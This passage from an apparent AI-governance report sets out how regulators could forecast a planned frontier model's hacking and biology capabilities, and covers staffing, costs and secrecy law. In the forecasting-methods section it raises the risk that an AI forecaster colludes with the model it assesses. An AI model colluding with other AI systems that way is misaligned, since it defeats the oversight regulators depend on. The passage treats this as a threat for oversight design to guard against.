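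Cheng and colleagues compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line, on which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. The two were often nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted. An official with only the early results would have had no good reason to prefer either one. For the mixed run, the straight line's forecasts would have been too high by a growing margin.

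In most of these experiments, especially in maths, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to solve a problem on its first try but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 tries. On a planning task that the original model almost always failed, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent for one try and from 34 to 51 per cent for 1,024 tries. A hacker who can try repeatedly without being noticed needs only one success, so for hacking the regulator should forecast the chance of success over many attempts as well as the average score.

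*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) extends such forecasts further, predicting how video-game agents trained at Google DeepMind would perform with 10 and 100 times the compute. The average game score extrapolated poorly, but a chess-style rating, based on how often one agent outscored another on the same level, extrapolated well. A regulator could try something similar by comparing how often successive models do better on the same hacking task. But the largest game run used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Zheng and colleagues doubt that every kind of task has a scaling law, so their result is more useful for choosing a measure than for judging how accurate a forecast will be.

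For the invented plan, suppose the developer estimates from earlier runs that its new reinforcement learning could raise the hacking score by at most 12 points. The planned stage uses twice the compute needed to get half of that gain, and the exponent is 1. The expected gain is then 12 / (1 + 1/2), or 8 points.

These 8 points must be in addition to the predecessor's own gain from post-training, because the forecast started from the predecessor's score of 30 per cent, which already includes that gain.

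### Tools and the computing budget

Users can make a model more capable without further training by putting it inside a scaffold, software that lets it use tools or divide a job into steps. On SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, AISI found that the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent in late 2024, compared with the best model in a basic scaffold. The difference later shrank, though AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful or the benchmark had become too easy. A training plan can't describe scaffolds that other people will build after the model's release, so the forecast needs to allow for them.

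The computing budget may matter more. AISI reported in March 2026 that larger budgets raised success rates on hacking tasks and that newer models made better use of the extra tokens. Its July 2026 briefing, *More compute, more capability*, measured the effect over a wider range of budgets. About 8 per cent of the tasks in its main hacking suite needed at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. A test that stopped earlier would have recorded those tasks as failures.

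AISI also measured how the token limit changes a model's time horizon on hacking tasks at an 80 per cent success rate. For the best recent models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. A low limit is most likely to reduce success on long tasks because they need the most tokens. One simulated attack on a company network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

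Newer models gain more from a high token limit, so testing at a low limit also makes progress look slower. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The slope of 1.5 in the invented forecast came from two older models. If the regulator tested both at a low limit, the forecast would probably underestimate what the new model can do at a high one.

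Extra computation does not help on every task. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, as in coding and hacking. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting ability as a function of the computation used, instead of as one score. A regulator's forecast could likewise give one probability for the developer's standard test budget and another for the most computation a well-funded attacker could afford.

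### How AISI's cyber trend changed

Forecasters can also account for all these sources of improvement by extending a trend in test results, which already includes their combined effect. But such a trend can quickly become outdated, as AISI's work on hacking shows. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that May. This raises the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both substantially exceeded either trend.

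In December 2025, AISI described 8 months as an upper bound on the doubling time. It checked the later estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single older model determined the trend. But this check did not indicate how the next two models would perform, and a regulator that used such a range as its margin of error would be far too confident.

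Nobody knows how large the jump was, because the tests were too easy to measure it. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or part of a new, faster one, and its list of posts up to late October 2026 includes no later update on the doubling time. A regulator forecasting a model's capabilities should choose a benchmark hard enough that the planned model is unlikely to solve nearly all of it.

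Forecasters should also specify which version of the model their forecast covers. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a later version, which in 3 of 10 attempts completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. A forecast that is accurate for the version a developer first submits for testing could still be wrong about the version the developer releases.

### From a test score to harm

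Even a correct forecast of a test score doesn't show how much harm the model could help someone do. In biology, for example, AISI reported in 2025 that models outperformed PhD-level experts on written questions and on advice about experiments that had gone wrong. In another AISI study, non-experts wrote instructions for viral recovery, a laboratory procedure. The odds of writing a workable set were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier AI models as for those who had only the internet. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), about 54 per cent of the AI group would have. But the participants only had to write the instructions, so the result doesn't show whether they could have carried out the procedure.

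Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices did laboratory work. Of those who had help from AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. Good written advice did not lead to more completed work, perhaps because it does little to make up for a lack of practical skill.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than these percentages might suggest. If the groups were about equal in size, only four people finished in one and five in the other. A rough calculation gives a 95 per cent range for the effect of AI on the completion rate, from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of 6, so the result is compatible with AI help nearly doubling the rate. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later ones may be more useful. The trial shows that a regulator can't infer a large increase in novices' practical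 ability from high scores alone, but it doesn't rule out a smaller increase, or one among people with laboratory training.

For hacking, the gap between a test and real harm is probably narrower, because a model can carry out an attack itself, as OpenAI's agents did against Hugging Face. But AISI's simulated company networks have no active defences and the model starts with access to them, so a model that succeeds there may fail against a well-defended bank. A regulator should therefore set a separate danger line for each kind of harm, using tests as close as possible to what an attacker would have to do.

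### Ways of reaching a probability

A curve fitted to past results takes little effort to produce and is easy for others to check, but it can fail when a developer finds a better method, as AISI's experience shows. People can account for a new method in the plan before it appears in any test results.

A regulator could ask AI experts to estimate this chance, but their record gives reason for caution. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Asking more experts wouldn't correct an error they share. If a panel had answered enough earlier questions about similar models, the regulator could measure the panel's average error and adjust for it.

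Another option is to ask superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Abaluck cites results from ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability, in which superforecasters did better than both the general public and AI models on the same questions in July 2024. AI models have since improved, and Abaluck estimates that the best ones are now about as accurate as the median member of the public but still less accurate than superforecasters.

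This comparison is indirect, because no human forecasts exist for the 2025–26 questions. Abaluck connected the two periods through two older AI models, one from each period, which overlapped for six rounds of questions. The difference between the two models stayed fairly steady, which suggests that the newer questions were about as hard as the old ones. But human forecasters might have done better or worse on the newer questions than this method assumes. The questions were also general, so the results don't show who would be best at predicting what a planned AI model can do.

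AI forecasters can read far more of a developer's records than a panel could, and can update their estimates whenever the plan changes. The comparison did not test these advantages. Abaluck says AI forecasters still need to show that inside information lets them beat public forecasts on questions such as how an unreleased model will score. He also worries that an AI forecaster might collude with the model it is assessing, and would use several forecasters of different origins to make collusion harder.

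A regulator could test AI forecasters on training runs that have already finished. It would show them only the records from before each run and compare their forecasts with the actual scores. The scores would have to be unpublished, because a forecaster might otherwise have learned them during its own training. Superforecasters could take the same test if the developer let them see its records.

Until someone runs such tests, the safest course is probably to combine a fitted curve with the judgement of several proven forecasters. The forecasters should give their probabilities before seeing the curve's estimate, because otherwise they may stay too close to it. A large disagreement between the forecasters and the curve would be a reason to look for something in the plan that the curve leaves out.

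### The chance that the invented model crosses the line

Suppose the regulator expects a score of 60 per cent before allowing for the new post-training, with a standard deviation of 12 points. If its errors follow a bell curve, the score has about a two-in-three chance of falling between 48 and 72 per cent. The 12 points are an assumption. A regulator with a long record of forecasts would use the typical size of its past errors, but a new one has to choose a figure. A figure based on published errors from much smaller models would probably be too low.

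The regulator sets the danger line at 70 per cent, which is 10 points, or 0.83 standard deviations, above the expected score. The chance of crossing it is

1 − Φ((70 − 60) / 12) = 1 − Φ(0.83) ≈ 20 per cent,

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. With the 8-point gain from post-training, the expected score rises to 68 per cent. The line is then only 0.17 standard deviations away, and the chance of crossing it is about 43 per cent.

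These figures replace the 10 per cent chance assumed when the plan's break-even points were calculated. At 20 per cent, the regulator should still let the run start and require the extra safeguards, which are justified above 3 per cent. At 43 per cent, a six-month delay is justified, because the threshold for it is 37.5 per cent. A regulator that left out post-training would therefore make the wrong decision, even if its forecast from pre-training were sound.

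The table shows what happens if the regulator draws the line 5 points lower or higher.

| Danger line | Chance of crossing, without the post-training gain | Chance of crossing, with the 8-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 34% | 60% |
| 70% | 20% | 43% |
| 75% | 11% | 28% |

With the post-training gain included, moving the line from 70 to 75 per cent reverses the decision to delay. A smaller standard deviation would also reverse it. If the regulator believed its typical error was only 6 points, the chance of reaching a line at 70 per cent would be 5 per cent without the gain and 37 per cent with it, and 37 per cent is slightly too low to justify a delay.

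The danger line is a judgement. No experiment can show that a model which solves 71 of 100 hacking tasks is dangerous and one which solves 69 is safe. Experts can compare the tasks a model would have to solve to reach 70 per cent with the steps in real attacks, and examine what earlier models with known scores could do outside the tests. Reasonable people could still disagree by 5 or 10 points about where to draw the line.

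One way to account for this is to estimate how likely a model on each side of the line is to be dangerous in practice. Suppose the experts think a model scoring above 70 per cent has a 70 per cent chance of being able to carry out a serious attack, and a model scoring below that has a 5 per cent chance. With the post-training gain included, the overall chance of that capability is 0.43 × 0.70 + 0.57 × 0.05, or about 33 per cent. That is below the break-even point for a delay, so the regulator should let the run start with safeguards, even though the forecast of the score hasn't changed.

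The regulator should write down the danger line, the test budget and the reasons for both before it calculates the probability. Otherwise an official who already wanted to stop or allow the run could get the desired answer by moving the line a few points.

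## Staff, experience and money

A team of about a dozen people could forecast the hypothetical model's abilities within a few weeks if some of them had planned large training runs. Few people in government have that experience, and frontier developers pay many times a civil servant's salary for it.

People with this experience can judge whether the compute, data and design in a plan fit together. Even adding up the compute takes judgement. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that training runs routinely fail partway and restart from an earlier saved version, and ask whether a regulator should count the repeated work twice. Someone who had managed such a run would ask how often the developer expects to restart, and would be suspicious of a plan that left no time for restarts.

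The team also needs statisticians to fit the curves and estimate how wrong the curves could be. Specialists in biology and cyber security have to decide which test scores would indicate danger. According to AISI, the analysis behind such decisions often requires highly sensitive information about threats, so these specialists will probably need security clearance. Professional forecasters give their own probabilities to compare with the curves, and security staff protect the training plan while the others work on it.

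### What the existing bodies have

AISI comes closest to having the whole team. It reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year (about $88 million) and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Some of its leaders have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its interim director was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The government promised AISI a further £120 million in October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, though it is unclear how many years this covers.

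AISI also shows that a government can hire AI researchers quickly. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), chair Ian Hogarth recalls that the responsible department had only one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. Within a year AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, over twice as many people as a small forecasting team would need.

AISI may have more trouble getting developers' training plans. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how developers train their top models. AISI, however, claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies discuss their safety methods with AISI but keep their training recipes to themselves. AISI would then still lack most of what it needs for a forecast.

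CAISI is much smaller than AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and the rest from half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. Transformer also reported that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff, which suggests that CAISI had about 30 people. They include Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer says the group has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington.

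CAISI has struggled to keep its leaders. The White House removed Collin Burns as director in April after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that Burns's replacement resigned after three months. In November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI still had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. A forecasting team needs several years of stable work to learn from its mistakes, but Congress has not given CAISI a permanent legal basis.

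The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three, but few staff to apply them to frontier models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit responsible. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* gives about 35 of the office's roughly 145 staff, and attributes slow recruitment to the EU's rigid pay scales. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described 38 people as an addition to the office. Those 38 were probably the existing unit rather than new staff, because a late-September New York Times article, summarized in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), still put the unit at about 40.

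The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Matthieu Delescluse, who now leads it, has a doctorate in neuroscience and a long career in EU telecoms and technology policy, but no direct experience of AI safety. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to expand the team to 160 people by 2030.

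The table compares what is publicly known about these bodies with the jobs a forecast requires. A body marked "Not stated" may employ people to do that job without saying so publicly.

| Job | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning large training runs | Staff from frontier developers, exact experience not stated | At least one senior researcher from OpenAI | Not stated |
| Statistics | Yes, it fits its own capability trends | Not stated | Not stated |
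| Biology and cyber security | Teams in both | Has helped build a chemistry benchmark | Supervises both risks, specialists not stated |
| Professional forecasting | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Security | Staff from intelligence agencies | Not stated | Not stated |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) was still hiring managers for its specialist teams in summer 2026. It advertised London jobs for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* and a *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio*. A lack of professional forecasters is the easiest gap to fill, because a regulator can hire them for a few days per plan.

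### The cost of a desk team

The cheapest design is a desk team, which reads the developer's filings, fits curves to the results the developer supplies and trains no models. A team of 14 might have three people who have planned large training runs, two statisticians, two cyber specialists, two biologists, two forecasters, two security staff and a manager. At an average salary of $150,000, plus 60 per cent for pensions, offices and equipment, they would cost about $3.4 million a year. Secure rooms and outside forecasters would add $0.6 million, for a total of $4 million. These are all assumptions, but the salary is in line with AISI's, where most staff can earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000.

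Spending $4 million would take less than 5 per cent of AISI's yearly funding, but 40 per cent of what Congress provides to CAISI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI needs more money to attract experts who could easily earn more in industry, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million a year, though the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million.

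The weakest part of this budget is pay for the three people who have planned large runs. The New York Times reports that many of AISI's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. If the government had to pay these three $2 million each, the desk team's yearly cost would rise from $4 million to about $9.6 million, nearly all the money Congress gives CAISI. AISI's experience suggests that some people will accept much less, but a plan that depends on keeping three of them could easily fail.

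The workload depends on how many plans arrive. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten frontier developers in the United States. If eight developers each file two plans a year, and each plan takes 20 person-weeks, the team needs 320 person-weeks. Its 11 specialists, excluding the manager and security staff, have about 480 available. The European Commission would have a harder time, because its low threshold could cover tens of models. Thirty plans would need 600 person-weeks, the work of about 14 people, or more than a third of the AI Office's unit. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly think that compute thresholds in general could draw scarce staff away from the most dangerous systems. They would regulate developers based on their research spending.

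### The cost of training small models

A larger team could train its own series of small models, so it would not have to accept the developer's curves on trust. It could also try the hinted tests of van Adrichem and colleagues on its own models. For the invented plan, suppose the team compares two training methods, one resembling the predecessor's and one resembling the new model's. It tries many settings on the smallest models, where a mistake wastes little compute, and only one on the largest. It also gives the largest models reinforcement learning that uses two-thirds as much compute as their pre-training, the same proportion as in the full run.

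| Pre-training compute per model | Models for each method | Total for both methods |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 64 | 0.13 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 16 | 0.32 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10²² FLOP | 4 | 0.80 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 10²³ FLOP | 1 | 2.00 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning for the largest | 1 | 1.33 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Whole series | | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP |

The full run uses 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the series takes

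4.6 × 10²³ / 1.5 × 10²⁶ ≈ 0.3 per cent

as much. The developer's 40,000 chips could finish it in about eight hours. The regulator, with 500 similar chips at the same 40 per cent utilisation, would need about 27 days. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the computation would cost just under $1 million. Doubling that to allow for failed runs and the lower efficiency of small jobs gives $1.9 million per series.

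The team could not afford to train a series for every plan, so suppose it does this only for the four most worrying plans each year. It would also need 12 more people to prepare data, run the training and build tests.

| Yearly cost (assumed) | Desk team | Team that also trains small models |
|---|---|---|
| People | $3.4 million for 14 | $6.2 million for 26 |
| Computing | Negligible | $7.6 million for four series |
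| Secure rooms, outside forecasters and data | $0.6 million | $2.1 million |
| Total | $4 million | $16 million |

Sixteen million dollars is slightly more than CAISI's entire funding for 2026, including the loan, and about 18 per cent of AISI's. AISI might pay much less, since it already has access to public computers. The Institute for Security and Technology argued in June 2026 that an agency with $100 million a year would be limited more by the cost of experts than by computing, because running tests on a finished model is comparatively cheap. Experts are also the larger cost for the desk team, but training small models raises computing to almost half the total.

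Even the largest models in this series have only 10²³ FLOP of pre-training, and the planned model has 900 times as much. Adding a model of 10²⁴ FLOP for each method would reduce the gap to 90 times and add about $8 million to the cost of each series, with the same allowance for waste. A regulator might do this once a year, for the plan that worried it most.

Even with more money, the team could not reproduce the developer's private data and methods. The training data can include licensed documents, customer records and examples written by an unreleased model. The developer's code also contains many small choices that affect how well a model learns, and its reinforcement learning depends on which tasks it has collected and how it scores attempts. Without these, the regulator would measure how fast its own training method improves with scale. That would help it spot an implausible claim, but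 a forecast for the planned model based on those measurements could be badly wrong, because Krajewski and colleagues found that changing the data mix alone can sharply alter test scores.

A desk team with the developer's complete small-model results would probably make a better forecast than the larger team without them. A regulator that had $16 million and could obtain those results should therefore start with the desk team and spend some of the remaining money on checking the results, for example by retraining a few of the developer's small models with the developer's data and code.

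### Employees, contractors and staff on loan

Government employees are the obvious choice to make the final forecast, because they answer to the public and can keep a record over many years. But the people best qualified to judge a developer's plan have usually worked for a developer. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks this makes movement between government and industry almost unavoidable. It recommends rules that keep staff away from cases involving their former employers, barriers between conflicting work, and a waiting period before staff take certain jobs. It also notes that the fast hiring powers used for the US semiconductor programme, which OpenAI suggested for CAISI, would not reduce the pay gap between government and industry.

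AISI's chair sold his stake in Anthropic to deal with one conflict of interest. According to The New York Times, he called the decision expensive. A regulator can't ask most recruits to give up that much, but it can at least require them to sell shares in the companies they will assess. Previous employment is harder to deal with. According to MeriTalk, which cites the Washington Post, the White House removed Burns from CAISI after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. If having worked for one developer disqualifies someone altogether, a regulator will have very few people left to choose from who have planned a frontier training run.

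A six-month waiting period before staff could join any frontier developer would also deter some good candidates from applying. The government could pay staff during the wait. With four departures a year at $75,000 each, this would cost $300,000 a year, a small expense compared with losing a recruit or having a forecaster go easy on a future employer.

Kratsios favours short "tours of duty", in which experts leave industry to work temporarily in government. These tours would keep the team's knowledge current, but if they lasted two years, half of a 14-person team would leave every year. Many forecasters would leave before anyone knew whether their forecasts were right, and some would return to companies whose plans they had read. At least the statisticians and whoever keeps the records should be permanent.

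Private assessors can pay market salaries because civil service rules don't apply to them. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that a federal task force is considering independent auditors who would report to company boards, while officials would still be able to check compliance. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an auditor paid by the company it audits has a conflict of interest, which regular rotation and independent selection can reduce. A regulator that buys forecasts from contractors should choose and pay them itself, and should refuse firms that also sell services to the developer.

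Few private firms can currently audit frontier AI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The US government relies on accredited private assessors to check the security of cloud services because there are too many services for officials to examine, but there are only about five frontier developers. The institute argues that, with so few developers, government assessment may be faster to set up and easier to keep independent than private assessment. The argument is stronger for forecasting, because each extra firm that reads a training plan could leak it.

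Staff on loan from developers would bring the most recent experience, and their employers might continue to pay them. But because they would expect to return, they couldn't fairly judge their own company's plan, and no rival would want them to see its plan. They could still help design the filing form, teach the permanent staff how large training runs work, or review old cases once the secrets in them were no longer sensitive. The Institute for Security and Technology accepts that CAISI will need industry's help with its methods, but wants CAISI to have the final say over them. Loans between governments avoid the worst of these conflicts. In 2024, AISI announced a partnership with Canada's AI safety institute that included ways of exchanging staff.

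Most regulators could sensibly have a permanent team make every forecast, use contractors for narrow technical jobs, and keep industry staff away from live plans.

### What happens when the team is late

The desk team has enough people for an average year, but developers will not space their plans evenly. Suppose six plans arrive in one month and the law allows six weeks for each. The plans would need 120 person-weeks of work, but the team's 11 specialists can do only 66 in six weeks, so the team could finish only three plans on time.

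OpenAI's proposed framework would treat a missed deadline as permission to release a finished model. To avoid that, the Institute for Security and Technology suggests either matching the agency's funding to its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. In the invented example, an extension of about five weeks would allow time to finish all six forecasts. It would also delay the developers by the same amount, so a government that chose this rule should have to pay for enough staff to make extensions rare.

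The institute also warns against giving a new agency too many unfamiliar jobs at once. OpenAI wants CAISI to test models, write standards, certify assessors, coordinate across governments and measure how far AI is automating its own development. All of this work would need the same experts as forecasting.

### A working example: new chemicals in the United States

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has made broadly similar predictions since 1979. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that wants to make or import a chemical not on the national inventory must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts. The company supplies the chemical's structure, its intended uses, the expected quantity, likely exposure and any test results it already has. The law does not require new safety tests before filing. In 2005, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits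 federal agencies for Congress, reported an EPA estimate that only about 15 per cent of notices included health or safety test data.

For the rest, EPA staff predict the hazard from the structure. Chemists estimate basic properties, such as how easily the substance dissolves in water. Toxicologists look for similar chemicals with known effects. For toxicity to fish, they can use a line fitted to tested chemicals of the same class, which relates the toxic dose to how readily a substance dissolves in fat rather than water. Like a scaling law, this method uses a simple, measurable quantity to predict something harder to observe. Engineers estimate how much of the chemical will reach workers and the environment. The staff then meet to decide which chemicals can go ahead and which need closer study, and the agency can impose restrictions or demand tests.

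The EPA can extend the 90 days by up to another 90. Until 2016, a company could start production if the period ended and the agency had not acted, much as OpenAI proposes for AI models. Congress then changed the rule so that the EPA has to reach a decision before production can begin. If the agency is late, it refunds the company's fee but still has to finish the review.

This protected the public from unreviewed chemicals and meant that delays hurt the companies instead. The GAO reported in 2023 that the EPA had usually missed the 90-day limit since the change, and that poor workforce planning had contributed. EPA officials blamed a shortage of staff and money. An AI regulator should expect similar delays if Congress or Parliament requires it to make decisions without giving it enough staff. It would receive far fewer filings than the EPA, which handles hundreds a year, but it would have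 much less experience.

The EPA's predictions had one unusually good test in the early 1990s, when the agency and the European Commission compared them with the basic test results that European law required companies to submit for new chemicals. The comparison covered more than 100 substances, and accuracy varied considerably between properties. The two bodies judged the approach useful for picking out chemicals that needed closer attention, but concluded that it would work better with some testing added. This is stronger support for using a forecast to direct scrutiny than for using one as the only ground for a refusal.

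Chemists have a large advantage over AI forecasters because they can compare a new substance with thousands that laboratories have already tested, often including a close relative. An AI forecaster has a few dozen frontier models at most, and Costa's audit showed that few of them have usable public data. The planned model will usually be larger than any of them, so the forecaster has to extrapolate. The developer can also change the data or training method halfway through the run, whereas a chemical keeps the structure its maker filed.

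## Protecting the developer's secrets

The regulator's forecast improves most when the developer shares its small-model results. In the invented example, those results narrowed the forecast to between 65 and 80 per cent. They are also among the most valuable things a thief could take, because they show which designs and settings work, and the developer may have spent months finding that out.

If a plan leaks, a rival company or a foreign state can copy a training method. A foreign state can also use details of the developer's sites and security to plan an attack. Traders can profit from knowing how strong the next model is likely to be.

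Stealing a method could save a rival some $630 million on one training run. The hypothetical run takes about 105 million chip-hours and costs $314 million at $3 an hour. If the threefold algorithmic gain considered earlier applies to the whole run, a rival without the method would need about $940 million of computation to match it. A state that cannot buy enough chips because of export controls might gain even more.

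The harm from trading on a leaked forecast depends on how much the forecast moves share prices. Reuters reports in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that developers are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible share listings. If a forecast changed the value of a $1 trillion company by 5 per cent (an invented figure), that would be a $50 billion change, and people who saw the forecast early could profit at the expense of other investors.

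Belfield discusses the commercial sensitivity of several items in a training plan but does not rank them. The ratings in this table are judgements.

| Item | Rival | Foreign state | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the run | Moderate: it can time a competing release | Moderate: it knows when to attack | High |
| Compute, number format and parameter counts | Moderate: they show costs and ambition | Moderate | Moderate |
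| Data mix | High | High | Low |
| Architectural changes | High | High | Low |
| Small-model results | Very high: they save the rival the experiments | Very high | Moderate |
| Post-training plan | Very high | Very high | Low |
| Expected computing budget in use | Low | Low | Moderate: it affects profit margins |
| AI's share of the research | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Cluster location and security measures | Low | High: they help an attacker | Low |
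| The forecast itself | Moderate | Moderate | High |

Developers have another reason to hide their data. Belfield mentions allegations that disclosing it would reveal copyrighted material and give the copyright owners evidence for lawsuits. A regulator has much less reason to protect a developer from such lawsuits.

A developer can make part of some items public and share the rest only with the government. For example, Belfield suggests that a company could say publicly whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell only the government its level on the five-level security scale from RAND, a research group.

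### Confidentiality law in the United States

A developer's protection under US law depends on whether it files its plan voluntarily and on who receives it.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Under Exemption 4, the agency may withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from someone outside government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer should therefore get that assurance in writing before filing anything.

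The exemption does not automatically cover a forecast the agency produced itself. The agency could withhold any part that would reveal the plan, and another exemption protects internal advice given before a decision. But the forecast would be harder to keep secret if officials formally adopted it as their reason for delaying a run.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's secrets without legal authority. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The Act also covers some private-sector staff on formal loan to an agency. It does not cover contractors in general or nonprofit evaluators, so the government has to bind them by contract.

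Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from industry. Under the same section, if a company asks for confidential treatment, nobody may publish what it supplied unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defence. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 relied on this Act, so filings under it would have had this protection, but a plan that a developer volunteers today would not. Section 705 lapses unless Congress renews it, so an official should check that it is in force.

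Agencies can generally share confidential business information with one another for official purposes. Congress can get it too, because the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act don't allow agencies to withhold records from it. An agency would normally ask a committee to keep a training plan confidential. But members have constitutional immunity for what they say in debate, so a developer could not sue a member who read its secrets into the record.

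A developer that learns an agency plans to release its secrets can ask a court to stop the release. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court decided that a company cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act but can challenge the agency's decision under general administrative law. After a disclosure, the developer may be able to claim compensation. The Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that disclosing a trade secret can be a taking of property if the government had explicitly promised confidentiality. Compensation is a poor remedy, though, because competitors would still know the developer's training methods.

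### Confidentiality law in Europe

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act covers more people than the US Trade Secrets Act. It binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the AI Act, which would include outside experts the AI Office hired to help with a forecast. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, and may request only data strictly necessary for their work.

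The Commission and national authorities can still exchange information with one another. They can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. British or American regulators could therefore lawfully receive a plan filed with the Commission if they had such an arrangement.

Article 78 contains no penalty for an official who leaks. EU staff have a separate duty of professional secrecy, and their employer can discipline them for breaching it. The developer could sue the EU for damages or ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision to release documents. Under the EU's rules on public access to documents, the Commission can refuse to release documents if doing so would harm commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing them.

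Article 78 could make forecasting harder because it requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. A forecaster wants to keep developers' old plans for years to check its forecasts and improve later ones. The AI Office should therefore include those purposes in its original request.

In Britain, where AISI is part of a government department, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts trade secrets unless the public interest favours release. It exempts information outright if disclosing it would be a breach of confidence for which the developer could sue.

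### Ways of giving access

The regulator can avoid many of these legal problems by leaving the secrets with the developer, but then it has less control over what it sees. The table lists the arrangements from least to most exposed, and its percentages refer to the invented plan.

| Arrangement | Forecast it allows | Who could tamper | Whether outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator sends code, developer returns results | Near the 65–80% range, if the results are complete | Developer, by omitting runs or swapping models | They can inspect the code, but not the results |
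| Staff read documents on the premises | Similar, with a better sense of the plan but less recalculation | Developer, by choosing the documents | No |
| Evaluators work inside the company | Potentially the best, with updates as the plan changes | Developer, by limiting systems and staff | In part, if evaluators can publish |
| Sealed computer releases a probability | Frequent estimates from full records | Developer, through the data; whoever supplies the forecasting models | Only by comparing old forecasts with results |
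| Full plan filed with the government | The 65–80% range, which any cleared official can recalculate | Developer before filing; officials or intruders afterwards | Other cleared bodies can |

**Sending code.** The regulator could write a program that runs its hacking benchmark on the developer's saved small models and returns only the scores. To make it harder for the developer to swap in different models, the regulator could first collect a hash of each one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but does not reveal what is in it. The regulator would then choose some models at random and watch the tests. Hashes do not expose a model that the developer never listed, so the regulator would also need to compare the list with the computing logs. The developer will also see the test tasks and could train its next model on them, so the regulator needs new tasks each time.

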